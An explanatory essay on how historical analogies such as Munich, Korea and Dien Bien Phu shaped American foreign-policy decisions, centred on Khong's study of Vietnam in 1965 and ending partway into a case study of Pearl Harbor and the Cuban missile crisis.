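# Historical analogies in foreign-policy decisions: how they mislead and how to test them

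## What a historical analogy is and how it guides a decision

A historical analogy is the inference that two events that are alike in some ways will also be alike in another. Leaders often draw such analogies in foreign policy, where they must decide quickly and with poor information. In 1950 President Harry Truman compared the North Korean invasion of South Korea with the aggressions of the 1930s. After Iraq seized Kuwait in 1990, George H. W. Bush's administration constantly invoked both Munich and Vietnam (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2016). Writers on artificial intelligence and on rivalry between the United States and China now invoke the Manhattan Project (the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb), Sputnik (the Soviet satellite of 1957) and the Cold War. Historians, political scientists and psychologists have long disagreed about how much such comparisons change what governments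 do, and whether governments would do better without them.

### Source, target and inference

Psychologists call the familiar event the source and the unfamiliar one the target. Holyoak writes in *Analogy* that two situations are analogous when their parts are related in the same way, even if the parts differ. One of his examples is Charles Darwin, who reasoned from the breeding of farm plants and animals to the origin of species. Because no one in nature selects as a farmer does, Darwin needed a second analogy, to Thomas Malthus's account of competition in a growing human population.

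*When History Seems to Repeat Itself* (Ghilani, Luminet and Klein, 2022) presents a historical analogy as an argument in three steps: situation X led to outcome Y in the past; today's situation X′ is similar to X; therefore X′ will lead to an outcome similar to Y. The predicted outcome has not happened yet, so anyone who draws this conclusion has to assume that the causes of Y are at work again.

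Holyoak treats metaphor as a special kind of analogy in which the source and target always come from distant domains, and speakers often blend the two instead of matching them part by part. When Truman spoke of the "Iron Curtain" in 1950, his listeners could picture a closed frontier without inferring anything about Korea from the properties of iron.

Legal precedent, which Holyoak calls a formalised application of analogical reasoning, also differs from historical analogy because courts have rules about which earlier cases count. Opposing counsel will argue that the case at hand is different. Precedent also has authority, so a judge may have to follow one she thinks is mistaken. A past crisis has no such authority over a president, who can pick whichever one he likes. His only justification for using it is the factual claim that similar causes will have similar effects.

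To generalise from many cases, an analyst collects a set of comparable events, called a reference class, and counts how often each outcome followed. Someone reasoning this way about Korea would have looked at many invasions of small states and counted how often an unopposed invader went on to attack another state. An analogy draws on one event, or a few that people remember together, so it doesn't show how often an outcome follows.

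Governments also use the past in ways other than analogy. In *Statecraft, Decision-Making, and the Varieties of Historical Experience*, Inboden distinguishes predictive, prescriptive and existential uses of history in national security policy, and argues that scholars have viewed officials' use of history too narrowly.

### Munich and Vietnam

Two events recur in this literature far more than any others.

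In the summer of 1938 Adolf Hitler threatened war over the Sudetenland, the border region of Czechoslovakia, where about three million German speakers lived. On 30 September the leaders of Britain, France, Italy and Germany signed an agreement at Munich that gave the region to Germany. Czechoslovakia had no seat at the conference and lost its frontier fortifications along with the territory. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew home and announced "peace for our time". In March 1939 German troops occupied Prague and the rest of the Czech lands. In September Germany invaded Poland, and Britain and France declared war. Chamberlain's policy of meeting a rival's demands to avoid war was called appeasement, a word that had been respectable before 1939. Most people draw the lesson from Munich that concessions to an aggressor invite further aggression, so it is safer to resist early.

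The American war in Vietnam grew out of support for South Vietnam against communist North Vietnam and an insurgency in the South. American advisers were there in the 1950s. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson began sustained bombing of the North and sent ground combat units, and by 1968 more than half a million American troops were in the country. The United States signed a peace agreement in January 1973 and withdrew its remaining combat forces within weeks. North Vietnam captured the South's capital, Saigon, in April 1975. More than 58,000 Americans died, and estimates of Vietnamese deaths run from about one million to over three million. The usual lesson is that the United States should stay out of distant civil wars in which its local ally is weak and its own aims have no clear end.

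People have always disputed that second lesson. Nearly seventeen years after American involvement ended, an essay in VQR found that the country was still deeply divided over what the war had meant, and that people's conclusions largely followed their broader political beliefs. E-International Relations describes a revisionist school, sympathetic to intervention, which maintains that the United States could have won. For its members, the lesson of Vietnam is to stay the course. People who cite the same event may therefore draw different lessons from it.

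### Four steps, in Truman's broadcast of July 1950

North Korean forces crossed the 38th parallel, the line dividing the two Koreas, on 25 June 1950. On 19 July, in his *Radio and Television Address to the American People*, Truman (1950) said that the free nations had learned "the fateful lesson of the 1930's". The lesson was that aggression must be met firmly and that "Appeasement leads only to further aggression and ultimately to war." Psychologists break this kind of reasoning into steps, and readers can follow most of them in the broadcast and two other statements Truman made that summer.

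In **retrieval**, a new situation brings an old one to mind. In his message to Congress on the same day, Truman wrote that the events of the 1930s "were fresh in our memory" (Truman Library, 1950). The oldest of them, Japan's invasion of Manchuria, had happened nineteen years earlier, and every senior official in Washington had lived through all of them.

**Mapping.** The reasoner matches the people, states and causal relations of the source with those of the target. Truman named none of the episodes he had in mind. Ghilani and colleagues take him to mean Manchuria in 1931, Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 and finally Munich, which gives roughly these correspondences:

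| Role | The 1930s (source) | Korea in 1950 (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressor | Japan, Italy, Germany | North Korea and the wider communist movement |
| Victim | Manchuria, Ethiopia, Czechoslovakia | South Korea |
| Powers able to resist | Britain, France, the League of Nations | The United States and other UN members |
| Weak response | Protests and concessions | Diplomatic protests alone |
| Result of the weak response | More aggression, then world war | Not yet known |

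The analogy depends heavily on the first row. North Korea by itself could hardly have started a world war, so the comparison is frightening only if Hitler's counterpart is the Soviet Union or the communist movement it led. Truman did argue along those lines. He said that the attack showed that the "international Communist movement" was willing to conquer independent nations by armed invasion, and that Moscow had refused an American request to restrain the North Koreans.

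**Inference.** The reasoner fills the empty cell at the bottom right. Truman did this explicitly in a broadcast of 1 September, also reproduced by the Truman Library (1950). He said that one possible course had been to stop at diplomatic protests while the aggressors swallowed their victim, but that the history of the 1930s showed such appeasement was the sure road to world war. American Foreign Relations' *The Munich Analogy* describes the inference similarly. Once Truman and his advisers had classed the invasion with Hitler's aggressions, anything short of repelling it counted as appeasement.

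If unopposed aggression leads to more aggression, countries other than Korea were also in danger, and Truman warned on 19 July of similar attacks in other parts of the world. He asked for about $10 billion to enlarge and equip American forces, including an Army, Navy and Air Force larger than the fighting in Korea required. This one comparison thus gave him a description of the event, an estimate of the stakes and a course of action. The political scientist Yuen Foong Khong identifies six such uses of analogy, which he calls diagnostic tasks.

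The first inference includes a second, that firmness would have prevented the war. This is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if some earlier condition had been different. The record of the 1930s shows, at most, what followed when the powers gave way, so it cannot settle the counterfactual directly.

Inferences drawn from an analogy can be wrong, so the reasoner has to check them. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists three criteria: the matching must be structurally consistent, the inferences must not contradict what is already known about the target, and they should be relevant to the reasoner's goal, if there is one.

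Truman's comparison does better on some of these than on others. It is fairly consistent if the Soviet Union is compared to Germany throughout, but less so if the comparison switches between North Korea and the Soviet Union. The facts of the target, Korea in 1950, differed greatly from those of 1938. The Soviet Union and the United States had used the 38th parallel in 1945 to divide the task of accepting Japan's surrender, as Truman himself explained that evening, so the invasion had features of a civil war that Germany's claim on Czechoslovakia lacked. Munich was a concession negotiated before any fighting, whereas in Korea the fighting had begun. The Soviet Union had also tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, which made firmness riskier than it would have been in 1938. The lesson is relevant to whether to resist, but not to where to stop. Truman's broadcast does not cite any of these differences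 as a reason for caution, but a wartime address would be unlikely to, and officials may have weighed them in private.

Holyoak adds that the reasoner sometimes goes on to abstract a general scheme that covers both source and target. "Aggression must be met firmly" already has that form, and it reads like a law of international politics even though its support comes from a single decade.

### Surface similarity, structural similarity and the causal claim

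Two events have surface similarity when they share features that play no causal role, such as names, places or images. They have structural similarity when they share the causal relations that produced the source event's outcome. Holyoak illustrates structural similarity with electrons in a circuit and passengers in a crowded subway tunnel. Electrons do not resemble people, but a resistor reduces the current for much the same reason that a narrow gate reduces the flow of passengers.

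Only structural similarity supports a prediction, but laboratory studies have found that surface similarity strongly influences which past event comes to mind. This is the main psychological reason to expect analogies to mislead. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the two kinds of similarity often occur together in ordinary life, so a superficial reminder can lead to a useful comparison.

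The Gulf War debate of 1990–91 illustrates the distinction. Opponents of the war invoked Vietnam, and the likeness was easy to see because American troops would again be fighting far from home. Farnam Street's *Lessons of the Past* objects that the terrain in Kuwait and Iraq was completely different and much more favourable to American forces. Terrain is a structural feature here, though it can sound like a surface one, because jungle cover was one reason American firepower achieved so little in Vietnam, and the desert offered no such cover.

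An analogy is therefore only as good as its causal claim, which is what people mean by the lesson of an event. People can draw two opposite lessons from the Second World War, and Ghilani and colleagues used both in their experiments. In one text, the harsh peace imposed on Germany at Versailles in 1919 helped to bring about the war, and in the other, the cause was the appeasement of 1938. A reader who accepts the first explanation will expect harshness towards a rival to end badly, while a reader who accepts the second will expect the same of leniency.

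Even a correct causal claim holds only under certain conditions. If the concession at Munich encouraged Hitler, it did so because his aims went far beyond the Sudetenland. A state that wanted only one province might have stopped there. The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* reports critics who argued that if the Trump administration let Russia keep eastern Ukraine, Russian assurances of peace would be worth no more than Hitler's. The argument holds if Russia's aims are open-ended, as Hitler's were, and testing that requires evidence about Russia rather than further study of 1938.

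### May's three claims and the evidence they call for

The modern debate owes much to the American historian Ernest May, who made three claims in *"Lessons" of the Past* (1973). The first is that beliefs about what history teaches often influence makers of foreign policy. The second is that these policymakers "ordinarily use history badly" (quoted in RealClearWorld's *What If We Are Wrong?*, 2021). According to Farnam Street's summary, he meant that they seize on the first analogy that comes to mind, without looking for others or asking how it might mislead them. The third is that they could use history better. May thought the past "an enormously rich resource for people who govern" (quoted in the Belfer Center's *Notable Applied History Quotes*, 2021).

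May's typical policy-maker applies the lessons of the previous generation. American leaders of the 1930s thought they were reliving the years before 1914 and chose isolation, which might have kept the country out of the First World War but did nothing to prevent the Second. According to RealClearWorld, Franklin Roosevelt was so intent on avoiding Woodrow Wilson's mistakes after 1918 that he worried too much about a German and Japanese revival and too little about the Soviet Union. Many historians share May's distrust of such analogies. History & Policy (2016) cites the influence of Munich on American policy in Vietnam and on British policy in the Suez crisis of 1956, when Britain joined an attack on Egypt after Egypt's president nationalised the canal.

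One objection to May's first claim is that leaders may choose a policy on other grounds and look for a precedent afterwards. E-International Relations describes people rewriting the history of a war to justify the lesson they want. Truman's broadcast is consistent with both accounts. By 19 July he had already sent land, sea and air forces to Korea, and he would have had good reason to mention the 1930s to the public whether or not they had influenced his decision in June.

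The second claim is about frequency, which a list of disasters cannot establish. May wrote about a handful of American episodes in the year the United States left Vietnam, and historians study failed decisions more closely than uneventful ones. A good analogy that kept a government out of trouble may leave little record. A bad outcome also does not prove that the analogy was bad, because a leader can reason well and still fail.

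Researchers need to find out whether analogies shape decisions or only justify them, and whether they mislead more often than they help. Different kinds of evidence bear on each question. In an experiment, the researcher randomly assigns which past event each participant reads about, so a systematic difference in answers must come from the reading. But the participants are usually students or online volunteers who aren't making real decisions about war. Counts across many states and debates show how common analogies are and which policies go with them, but cannot easily rule out that an earlier preference produced both the policy and the analogy. Researchers can use counterfactual reasoning to examine the lesson itself, for instance by asking whether Hitler would have backed down in 1938 if Britain and France had been ready to fight. Trials of checking procedures test May's third claim, that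 people can learn to use analogies better.

The most direct evidence of whether analogies influence real leaders is in the archives. Minutes and memoranda written before a decision can show which options officials discarded and what reasons they gave one another at the time. Historians can follow this record step by step, a method political scientists call process tracing. But few decisions are fully documented, and officials choose arguments to persuade in private as well as in public, so the reasons they gave may not be the ones that moved them.

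## The archives on Vietnam in 1965

The American decision to fight in Vietnam left unusually full written records. In *Analogies at War*, Khong (1992) used them to ask whether analogies guide leaders or only help them defend choices they have already made. He argues that three comparisons explain what Lyndon Johnson's government did in 1965. The comparisons with Korea and Munich supported going to war, while the one with Dien Bien Phu was an argument against it. In May 1954, the Viet Minh, a communist-led independence movement, defeated a French garrison at Dien Bien Phu, a valley in northern Vietnam. That summer France accepted a settlement that ended its rule in Indochina and divided Vietnam in two.

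### The choices in front of Johnson

In November 1964 a group of officials under William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for Far Eastern affairs, narrowed American policy in Vietnam to three options. The United States could continue as before, aiding South Vietnam and answering the worst attacks with single air raids. It could bomb North Vietnam hard and fast until the North gave way. Or it could start with light bombing, increase the pressure gradually and offer to negotiate along the way. On 7 February 1965 the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South, attacked an American base at Pleiku and killed eight Americans. President Johnson ordered reprisal raids, and on 13 February he approved a sustained bombing campaign close to the gradual option, which began on 2 March.

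The bombing did not rescue the South Vietnamese government. In June General William Westmoreland, the American commander, asked for enough troops to bring the American and allied force to 44 battalions. On 27 July Johnson summed up his options for the National Security Council:

- use massive air power, including the bombers of the Strategic Air Command;
- get out;
- hold the force at about 80,000 men and accept further losses of territory;
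- ask Congress for several billion dollars and authority to call up the reserves, and declare a state of emergency;
- give the commanders the men they wanted without an emergency, and without provoking China or the Soviet Union.

Many of Johnson's advisers favoured the fourth course, and Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, had recommended calling up the reserves. Johnson chose the fifth. The next day he announced 50,000 more troops and said that others would follow as needed. An explanation of 1965 therefore has to cover both why Johnson committed troops and why he did so gradually and with so little publicity.

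### The six diagnostic tasks

Six days before that council meeting, Johnson and his principal advisers had discussed whether to send 100,000 troops. Khong recounts the scene in his first chapter. George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed sending them. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser and William's brother, attacked Ball's arguments, as did McNamara and Dean Rusk, the secretary of state. Then Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to South Vietnam, asked, "Can't we see the similarity to our own indolence at Munich?" He thought staying out carried the greater risk of a third world war.

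Khong writes the logic of a remark like Lodge's as AX:BX::AY:BY. Lodge saw Western indolence (X) in both Munich (A) and Vietnam (B). Munich had led to a world war (Y), so he expected Vietnam to lead to one too.

A policymaker can get more from an analogy than that one prediction. In the framework that Khong calls analogical explanation, or AE, an official uses an analogy for six diagnostic tasks. Three of them produce a policy: the official defines the situation, assesses the stakes and finds a remedy. With the other three he judges the remedy, or any rival to it, by estimating its chance of success, deciding whether it is morally right and identifying its dangers. For 1965 the answers come out roughly like this:

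| Task | Korea, 1950–53 | Munich and the 1930s | Dien Bien Phu, 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the situation | A communist North attacks a southern neighbour with outside backing | An aggressor makes an early move in a larger plan | Nationalists fight a Western army and its local allies |
| Assess the stakes | The rest of Asia, and the worth of American promises | World war | Mainly the outside power's own army and prestige |
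| Find a remedy | Send American troops | Resist early, by force if necessary | Cut losses and negotiate |
| Estimate success | Good: South Korea survived | Good, if resistance comes soon enough | Poor, even with a large army |
| Judge morality | Right: it defends a victim of aggression | Right: yielding would be shameful | Doubtful: the Americans inherit the colonial role |
| Identify dangers | China may enter the war | The danger lies in doing nothing | A long war that loses support at home |

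The Munich column is the vaguest. An official who accepts it knows that he must resist, but learns little about how many troops to send or what not to bomb. Korea had been an American war in Asia, with a known course and cost, so an official could draw much more detailed advice from it.

### Who used which analogy, and where

Khong counted the analogies that officials applied to Vietnam between 1950 and 1966, and listed the ten most frequent in public statements and the ten most frequent in private discussion. Officials drew on Korea more than on any other event. Rusk was the steadiest advocate of the Korean analogy. He had been assistant secretary of state for Far Eastern affairs when North Korea invaded the South in 1950, and had taken part in the decision to resist, which Truman justified by pointing to the 1930s. William Bundy also relied on the comparison.

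The government also used the Korean analogy in public. In February 1965 the State Department published a white paper, *Aggression from the North*, to justify the American role. The paper said North Vietnam was as committed to conquering the South as North Korea had been in 1950, but had learned from the Korean War to hide what it was doing.

The Munich analogy appeared in both Johnson's public statements and the private deliberations. At his press conference of 28 July, Johnson said that Hitler at Munich had taught Americans that success only feeds an aggressor's appetite. In *Beware of Munich*, Khong (2021) quotes a private note from the deliberations, "To give in = another Munich," and says that Johnson wrote it to himself. Khong's 2002 reply to a critic, however, places the words in McGeorge Bundy's handwritten notes. The note is therefore uncertain evidence of Johnson's own thinking,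 but on either account someone at the centre of the decision wrote it privately. Senator Mike Mansfield, an old friend of Johnson's, repeatedly warned him that Vietnam was not another Munich, presumably because he believed that Johnson took the comparison seriously.

Ball, an under secretary, made the comparison with the French defeat almost entirely in private memoranda and meetings. If he had told the press that the United States might end up like France, he would have damaged the policy and probably lost his job.

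### Why Korea pointed to a limited war

In the autumn of 1950 General Douglas MacArthur's forces drove the North Koreans back across the 38th parallel and advanced towards the Yalu, the river on the Chinese border. MacArthur told Truman that China was very unlikely to intervene. Within weeks, several hundred thousand Chinese troops forced his army into a long retreat, and the war went on until 1953.

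On 22 July 1965 President Johnson asked the military chiefs whether sending hundreds of thousands of men to Vietnam would bring in China and the Soviet Union. General Harold Johnson, the army chief of staff, did not think so. The president answered that MacArthur hadn't thought so in Korea either.

The exchange supports the part of Khong's argument that is hardest to get from any other source. An official who reasons from Korea will reject withdrawal because he believes the stakes are high and that American troops can save the South. He will reject holding at 80,000 men for much the same reason, since the South was then losing. He will also avoid a massive air assault or an invasion of the North because he remembers the Yalu. That leaves some form of measured escalation. Johnson's remarks to the council on 27 July fit this reading. He objected that an emergency and a large appropriation would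 let North Vietnam ask China and the Soviet Union for more help. In February, the administration had likewise chosen slow bombing over the fast campaign that many military chiefs wanted.

Containment, the policy of stopping communism from spreading, is the obvious rival explanation. Khong objects that it is too general, because it rules out little besides withdrawal. Someone who believed in containment could have supported the heavy bombing campaign, the gradual one, or full mobilisation in July, since each aimed to keep South Vietnam out of communist hands. The Korean analogy is consistent with the option Johnson chose but not with most of those he rejected.

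The argument works against containment as the sole explanation, but less well against containment combined with an ordinary fear of a wider war, which would also lead to limited intervention. Officials in 1965 had reasons to fear China apart from the Korean War. China bordered North Vietnam, was supplying it, and had tested an atomic bomb in October 1964. The best answer is that officials had learned in Korea what a war with China would be like, and that Johnson mentioned Korea when he explained his worry to a general. Even so, a president who knew nothing of China's intervention in Korea might have been just as careful.

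People also drew different lessons from Korea. Some army officers had come home determined never again to fight a limited land war in Asia, and anyone who held to that lesson in July 1965 would have argued for staying out or for using far more force. Ball also saw Korea as a warning, and at the 21 July meeting he showed Johnson a chart of how American support for the Korean War had fallen as casualties rose. Historians can't tell from the history of Korea alone which parts of the war Johnson and Rusk had in mind. They have to find that in the documents before they can use the comparison to explain Johnson's choice.

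### Documents and interviews

Khong uses two methods. In the congruence procedure, which the political scientist Alexander George developed, a researcher works out which options a belief favours and compares them with what the decision-maker did. A close fit shows that the belief could have produced the choice, but not that it did, because another belief may fit equally well. Khong therefore adds process tracing and looks for the analogies in the deliberations themselves. For the July meetings he had the notes of Jack Valenti, an aide to Johnson, which record who raised a comparison and who objected.

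He also interviewed twelve people who had worked in or around the two administrations, among them Rusk, both Bundys, Ball, Walt Rostow and the historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. Clark Clifford, who had advised Johnson against the July escalation, answered a question in writing. An interviewer can ask the people concerned directly whether they believed the comparisons they made, which the sceptic doubts.

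The interview answers should be treated with some caution. Khong spoke to Ball in July 1986, twenty-one years after the events, when everyone knew how the war had ended. A former official has an interest in saying that he sincerely misread history, because that is more honourable than having sent soldiers to protect a president's standing in Congress. But he also has a reason to be more candid than in 1965, because he no longer needs to win support for a policy. The interviews are most useful where they agree with a document written before the decision.

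### Ball's dissent

Ball had attacked the Korean comparison long before the July meetings. In a memorandum of 5 October 1964 he listed the ways in which South Vietnam differed from South Korea:

- The United Nations had authorised the defence of South Korea, and many other countries had contributed to it. In Vietnam the United States would be fighting largely alone.
- South Korea had a stable government under Syngman Rhee, whereas governments in Saigon kept falling.
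- The South Koreans had only recently gained their independence and were willing to fight for it. The South Vietnamese had lived with war for nearly twenty years.
- North Korea had sent about 100,000 troops across a recognised border. North Vietnam was infiltrating men slowly, and many countries considered the war an internal rebellion.

Most of these differences are structural, meaning that they concern the conditions that had allowed American troops to succeed in Korea: a government worth supporting, a local army that would fight, and an enemy that a conventional army could push back over a line. If Vietnam lacked these conditions, the success of 1953 was no reason to expect success there.

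Ball then drew an analogy to France's war in Vietnam instead. He had advised the French government as a lawyer in the 1950s and knew the war well. In a memorandum of June 1965 he reminded Johnson that France had lost with 250,000 experienced soldiers still in the field and 205,000 Vietnamese fighting beside them. He doubted that any number of foreign troops could beat the Viet Cong.

McGeorge Bundy replied in a memorandum on 30 June that France in 1954 was not a useful analogy for the United States in 1965. He argued that France had fought a colonial war with unstable governments and a divided public at home, while the United States was helping a people who had asked for help, had its own public's support, and had military power it had not yet used. Several of these points were true at the time. But American opinion could change in a long war, as Ball's chart of the Korean years suggested,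 and Bundy gave no good answer to the points Ball thought decisive, the enemy's endurance and the ally's weakness.

Khong attributes the failure of Ball's comparison partly to how people retrieve analogies. People recall events more easily when they have lived through them, and Rusk and his colleagues had been in the American government during the Korean War, while the defeat at Dien Bien Phu was French. Korea also resembled Vietnam on the surface, since both were Asian countries divided between a communist north and a south allied with the United States.

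Ball faced a further difficulty because his comparison predicted failure but showed little about the consequences of leaving, which worried Johnson most. On 21 July the president asked him whether other countries would call the United States a paper tiger if it broke the word of three presidents. Ball replied that it would be worse for everyone to see the strongest power in the world unable to beat guerrillas. His answer was reasonable, but it rested on his own judgement of the allies, and Lodge could counter it by invoking a world war.

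### Why officials kept their analogies

Ball had set out the differences in writing, so Johnson's advisers could not claim to be unaware of them. To explain why they carried on, Khong uses the psychology of schemas, the mental frameworks people use to organise what they know. People who have matched a new situation to a schema fill gaps in their information with what the schema leads them to expect. They also interpret new information to fit the schema, and they tend to keep the schema when the evidence for it weakens, which psychologists call perseverance.

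The infiltration of northern soldiers shows how this could work. An official thinking of Korea would see an invasion under way. If he learned that the numbers were small, he could conclude, as the white paper did, that the invader was concealing his role. Ball counted the lack of an open invasion as a major difference from Korea, but to officials who saw another Korea it became further proof of communist cunning. An official thinking of the French war would read the same reports as a sign that one part of a nationalist movement was helping the other.

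Another, less psychological explanation is that the president's advisers were protecting their own policy. By the summer of 1965 Rusk, McNamara and Bundy had defended the commitment for four years. Accepting Ball's criticism would have meant admitting that they had given the president bad advice and that Americans had died because of it. Bundy's memorandum on France shows that he could test an analogy carefully when he disliked its conclusion. He seems to have been protecting a policy as much as he was misled by a schema, though the documents seldom allow a historian to separate the two.

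### Could the analogies have come after the decision?

Sceptics think that policymakers use analogies to persuade. Schlesinger, whom Khong interviewed, had described the past as a grab bag with a prize for everybody. If the sceptics are right, Johnson's advisers wanted to hold South Vietnam for other reasons and cited Munich and Korea because those events supported the policy they already favoured.

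Khong claims that leaders think with analogies as well as using them to justify policies. His main evidence is that the comparisons turn up in private. A politician who needed Munich only to win over voters would have no reason to mention it to colleagues who already knew the real reasons for the policy. The Korean comparison also fits both the decision to intervene and the limits that Johnson placed on the intervention. Those limits were not easy to justify to the public, and a comparison used only as a justification would just have to make intervention look good.

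Advisers also try to persuade in private, as Lodge was doing when he argued in front of the president. The timing of the July meetings is an even greater problem. On 17 July, four days before Lodge spoke, Deputy Secretary of Defense Cyrus Vance cabled McNamara in Saigon that Johnson intended to go ahead with the deployment the military wanted. Johnson may have held the meetings to hear objections one last time, or to let his advisers commit themselves on the record. In either case, the analogies that people used on 21 and 22 July are poor evidence of how he made up his mind.

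The earlier documents are better evidence that officials relied on the Korean analogy. Ball would not have spent pages on Korea in October 1964 unless people in the government were using the comparison. The most striking evidence is a recorded telephone call that the Johnson Library released after Khong's book appeared. On 27 May 1964 Johnson told McGeorge Bundy that he had lain awake thinking about Vietnam and that it looked like another Korea. He expected the Chinese to come in, and he did not think that Vietnam was worth fighting for or that the United States could get out. He added that if you run from the communists, they may chase you into your own kitchen.

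The recording is strong evidence against the sceptics, because Johnson was using Korea in a worried private conversation more than a year before he sent the troops, when he had no decision to defend. It is also hard to reconcile with the neat version of AE. The table lists high stakes and a good chance of success as the lessons of Korea, but Johnson seems to have taken mainly the danger from it and doubted the rest. The lesson of Munich, which he expressed in his remark about the kitchen, kept him from leaving, along with whatever he feared would happen to him at home.

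### Domestic politics

Record (1998), in *Perils of Reasoning by Historical Analogy*, gives domestic politics as much weight as any other cause of the war. He says Johnson feared that abandoning South Vietnam would make him look "soft on communism" and that the backlash would destroy his presidency. Record calls Munich, with the domino theory that followed from it, perhaps the strongest influence outside domestic politics.

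Johnson would not leave Vietnam because he feared a backlash, and his domestic legislation can explain why he escalated so quietly. In *No Good Choices*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, Francis Bator, an economist who worked in Johnson's White House, argues that no one can understand the choices of July 1965 without knowing what was happening in Congress. On 30 June the House had nearly defeated the president's bill to subsidise rents for needy families. At the end of July, the House and Senate were due to negotiate final versions of the voting rights bill and the bill creating Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. Asking Congress for billions of dollars for the war and calling up reserves would have given conservatives an excuse to delay those bills.

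Together, these two motives account for the same combination of intervention and restraint as the Korean analogy does, so the congruence procedure can't distinguish between the two explanations. The documents show that both motives were present. On 19 July McGeorge Bundy gave Johnson a list of reasons for avoiding a billion-dollar appropriation, including that it would look like a challenge to the Soviet Union and that it would help the enemies of the president's domestic programme. On 27 July Johnson gave the council the foreign reason, which a president would prefer to have in the minutes.

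Domestic pressure has its own weakness as an explanation, because Johnson's advisers disagreed about what it required. In February 1965 Vice President Hubert Humphrey told him that, after his landslide in November, this was the year he could disengage with the least political risk. Johnson rejected the advice and kept Humphrey out of important discussions for some time. He therefore had to estimate the backlash, as he had to estimate China's reaction, and he probably relied on history to estimate the backlash too, because he had been in the Senate when Republicans blamed Truman for the communist victory in China.

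Duffy and Khong debated how far circumstances left Johnson free to choose in the *Japanese Journal of Political Science*. In *Give Structure Its Due*, Duffy (2001) called Khong's *Analogies at War* a serious work but argued that it underestimates structure, meaning the conditions that limit how people can interpret their situation. If the Cold War and American party politics made only hawkish comparisons respectable, the analogies merely passed those pressures on. Khong answered in *The Agent–Structure Debate and America's Vietnam Options* (2002) that Duffy had misread his assumptions and ignored newer research that supported the book. He added that Duffy asked for proof that people and structures shape each other without supplying any. Duffy (2003) replied in *The Agent-Structure Co-Constitution and the Vietnam Commitment Decisions* that Khong was treating individuals and structures as separate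 things. He thought this was inconsistent with Khong's claim to be a constructivist, a scholar who holds that interests and threats depend partly on how people understand them.

Much of this dispute is theoretical, but Ball and Humphrey provide some evidence. Both worked under the same Cold War and the same Congress as Rusk, yet both recommended a way out of the war, so those conditions did not lead every official to the same conclusion. Neither man persuaded the president. The conditions may have had more influence on which analogy prevailed than on which analogies officials could think of.

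### One war

In his first chapter, Khong gives examples from Woodrow Wilson to Ronald Reagan to show how common it is to reason by historical analogy, but he follows the record in depth only for Vietnam. The two decisions of 1965 are not independent tests, since the same small group made both within six months. The group was also unusual, because nearly all of its members had been adults in 1938 and several had held office during the Korean War, so they had vivid precedents in Munich and Korea. An administration without such memories might use analogies less, or only in speeches.

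Under President John F. Kennedy, several officials likened South Vietnam to Malaya, where Britain defeated communist guerrillas between 1948 and 1960, in part by moving villagers into guarded settlements. In 1962 the South Vietnamese government began a similar scheme with American support, the Strategic Hamlet Program. By 1965 Korea had become the leading comparison, and the United States had turned to bombers and infantry. This shift is consistent with analogies shaping policy, but the war had also changed. The hamlets had largely failed, and North Vietnam was starting to send regular army units south. Officials may have begun talking about Korea because they already saw the war as conventional.

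## Case studies of other decisions, from Korea to Kosovo

Truman's decision to fight in Korea is the oldest of the standard cases, and May built much of his argument on it. Before the invasion, the American government had concluded that South Korea was not worth a war. The Joint Chiefs of Staff judged in 1947 that the country had little strategic value, and the last American combat troops left in 1949. In January 1950 Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, left Korea outside the line he said the United States would defend in the Pacific. Truman reversed this policy within a week of the attack. Korea's strategic value had hardly changed in that week, so May, in a chapter called "History Overpowering Calculation", looked for the cause in the history that the invasion brought to mind.

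### Korea in June 1950

Truman wrote in his memoirs that he thought about Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria on the flight back to Washington on 25 June, but by the time he published the memoirs he had been making the comparison in public for years. A note his aide George Elsey made on 26 June, the second day of the crisis, is better evidence. It records Truman calling Korea the Greece of the Far East. Truman had sent aid to the Greek government in 1947, and the communist rebels there had since lost. He thought the Soviet Union would go no further if the United States stood firm as it had in Greece. So he was reasoning at least partly from a recent success of his own. Greece and the 1930s both suggested resisting, and the record doesn't show which influenced him more.

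The comparison with Hitler had also been around for months, but it persuaded Truman only after North Korea invaded the South. Newman (1998), in *The Most Powerful Engine Of Cold War Argument*, traces the comparison through NSC 68, a secret policy paper of April 1950 that called for a rapid military build-up. Its main author, Paul Nitze, believed the Soviet Union was planning world domination. George Kennan, Nitze's predecessor as head of policy planning, had argued in a February memorandum that the Soviet threat was mainly political and that Moscow had no programme of military conquest, but the memorandum never reached Acheson. Truman sent NSC 68 back with a request for cost estimates, and on 4 May he told reporters that the next defence budget would be smaller. Although he plainly sides with Kennan, the dates support Newman's view that NSC 68 would have had no influence without the Korean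 War.

Record thinks it was reasonable of Truman to treat the invasion as a Soviet one by proxy. Soviet occupation forces had put Kim Il Sung in power, and he went to Moscow for Stalin's permission to attack. Stalin gave it and supplied heavy weapons, including T-34 tanks that the South Koreans could not stop. But Stalin also wanted to avoid fighting the United States, and he agreed partly because he expected the Americans to stay out. This is good evidence that a clear American commitment beforehand might have prevented the war, but much weaker evidence that Stalin had a timetable for conquest like Hitler's. The South survived, though the war killed some 36,000 Americans and perhaps two million or more Koreans, many of them after the advance to the Yalu brought China into the war.

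### Pearl Harbor and the missiles in Cuba

American intelligence discovered Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 15 October 1962. The next day, President John F. Kennedy met a group of advisers, the ExComm, and nearly all of them expected to destroy the sites from the air without warning. Six days later he announced a naval blockade instead. Kennedy secretly taped many of the meetings, so historians can follow the change almost hour by hour. *Pearl Harbor In Reverse* (Tierney, 2007) attributes a large part of it to the analogy with Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor.

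Marshall Carter, the deputy director of the CIA, mentioned Pearl Harbor on the first evening. He feared what would follow a surprise attack, as four years of war had followed the Japanese one. The next day his superior, John McCone, used the comparison as a moral argument, warning that the United States would have to live with a "Pearl Harbor indictment". George Ball, who later opposed the troop increase in Vietnam, pointed out in a memorandum that evening that Americans had tried Japanese leaders as war criminals for the same kind of act. Tierney distinguishes moral analogies like this, which people use to judge whether an act is right, from strategic analogies, which they use to judge whether it will work.

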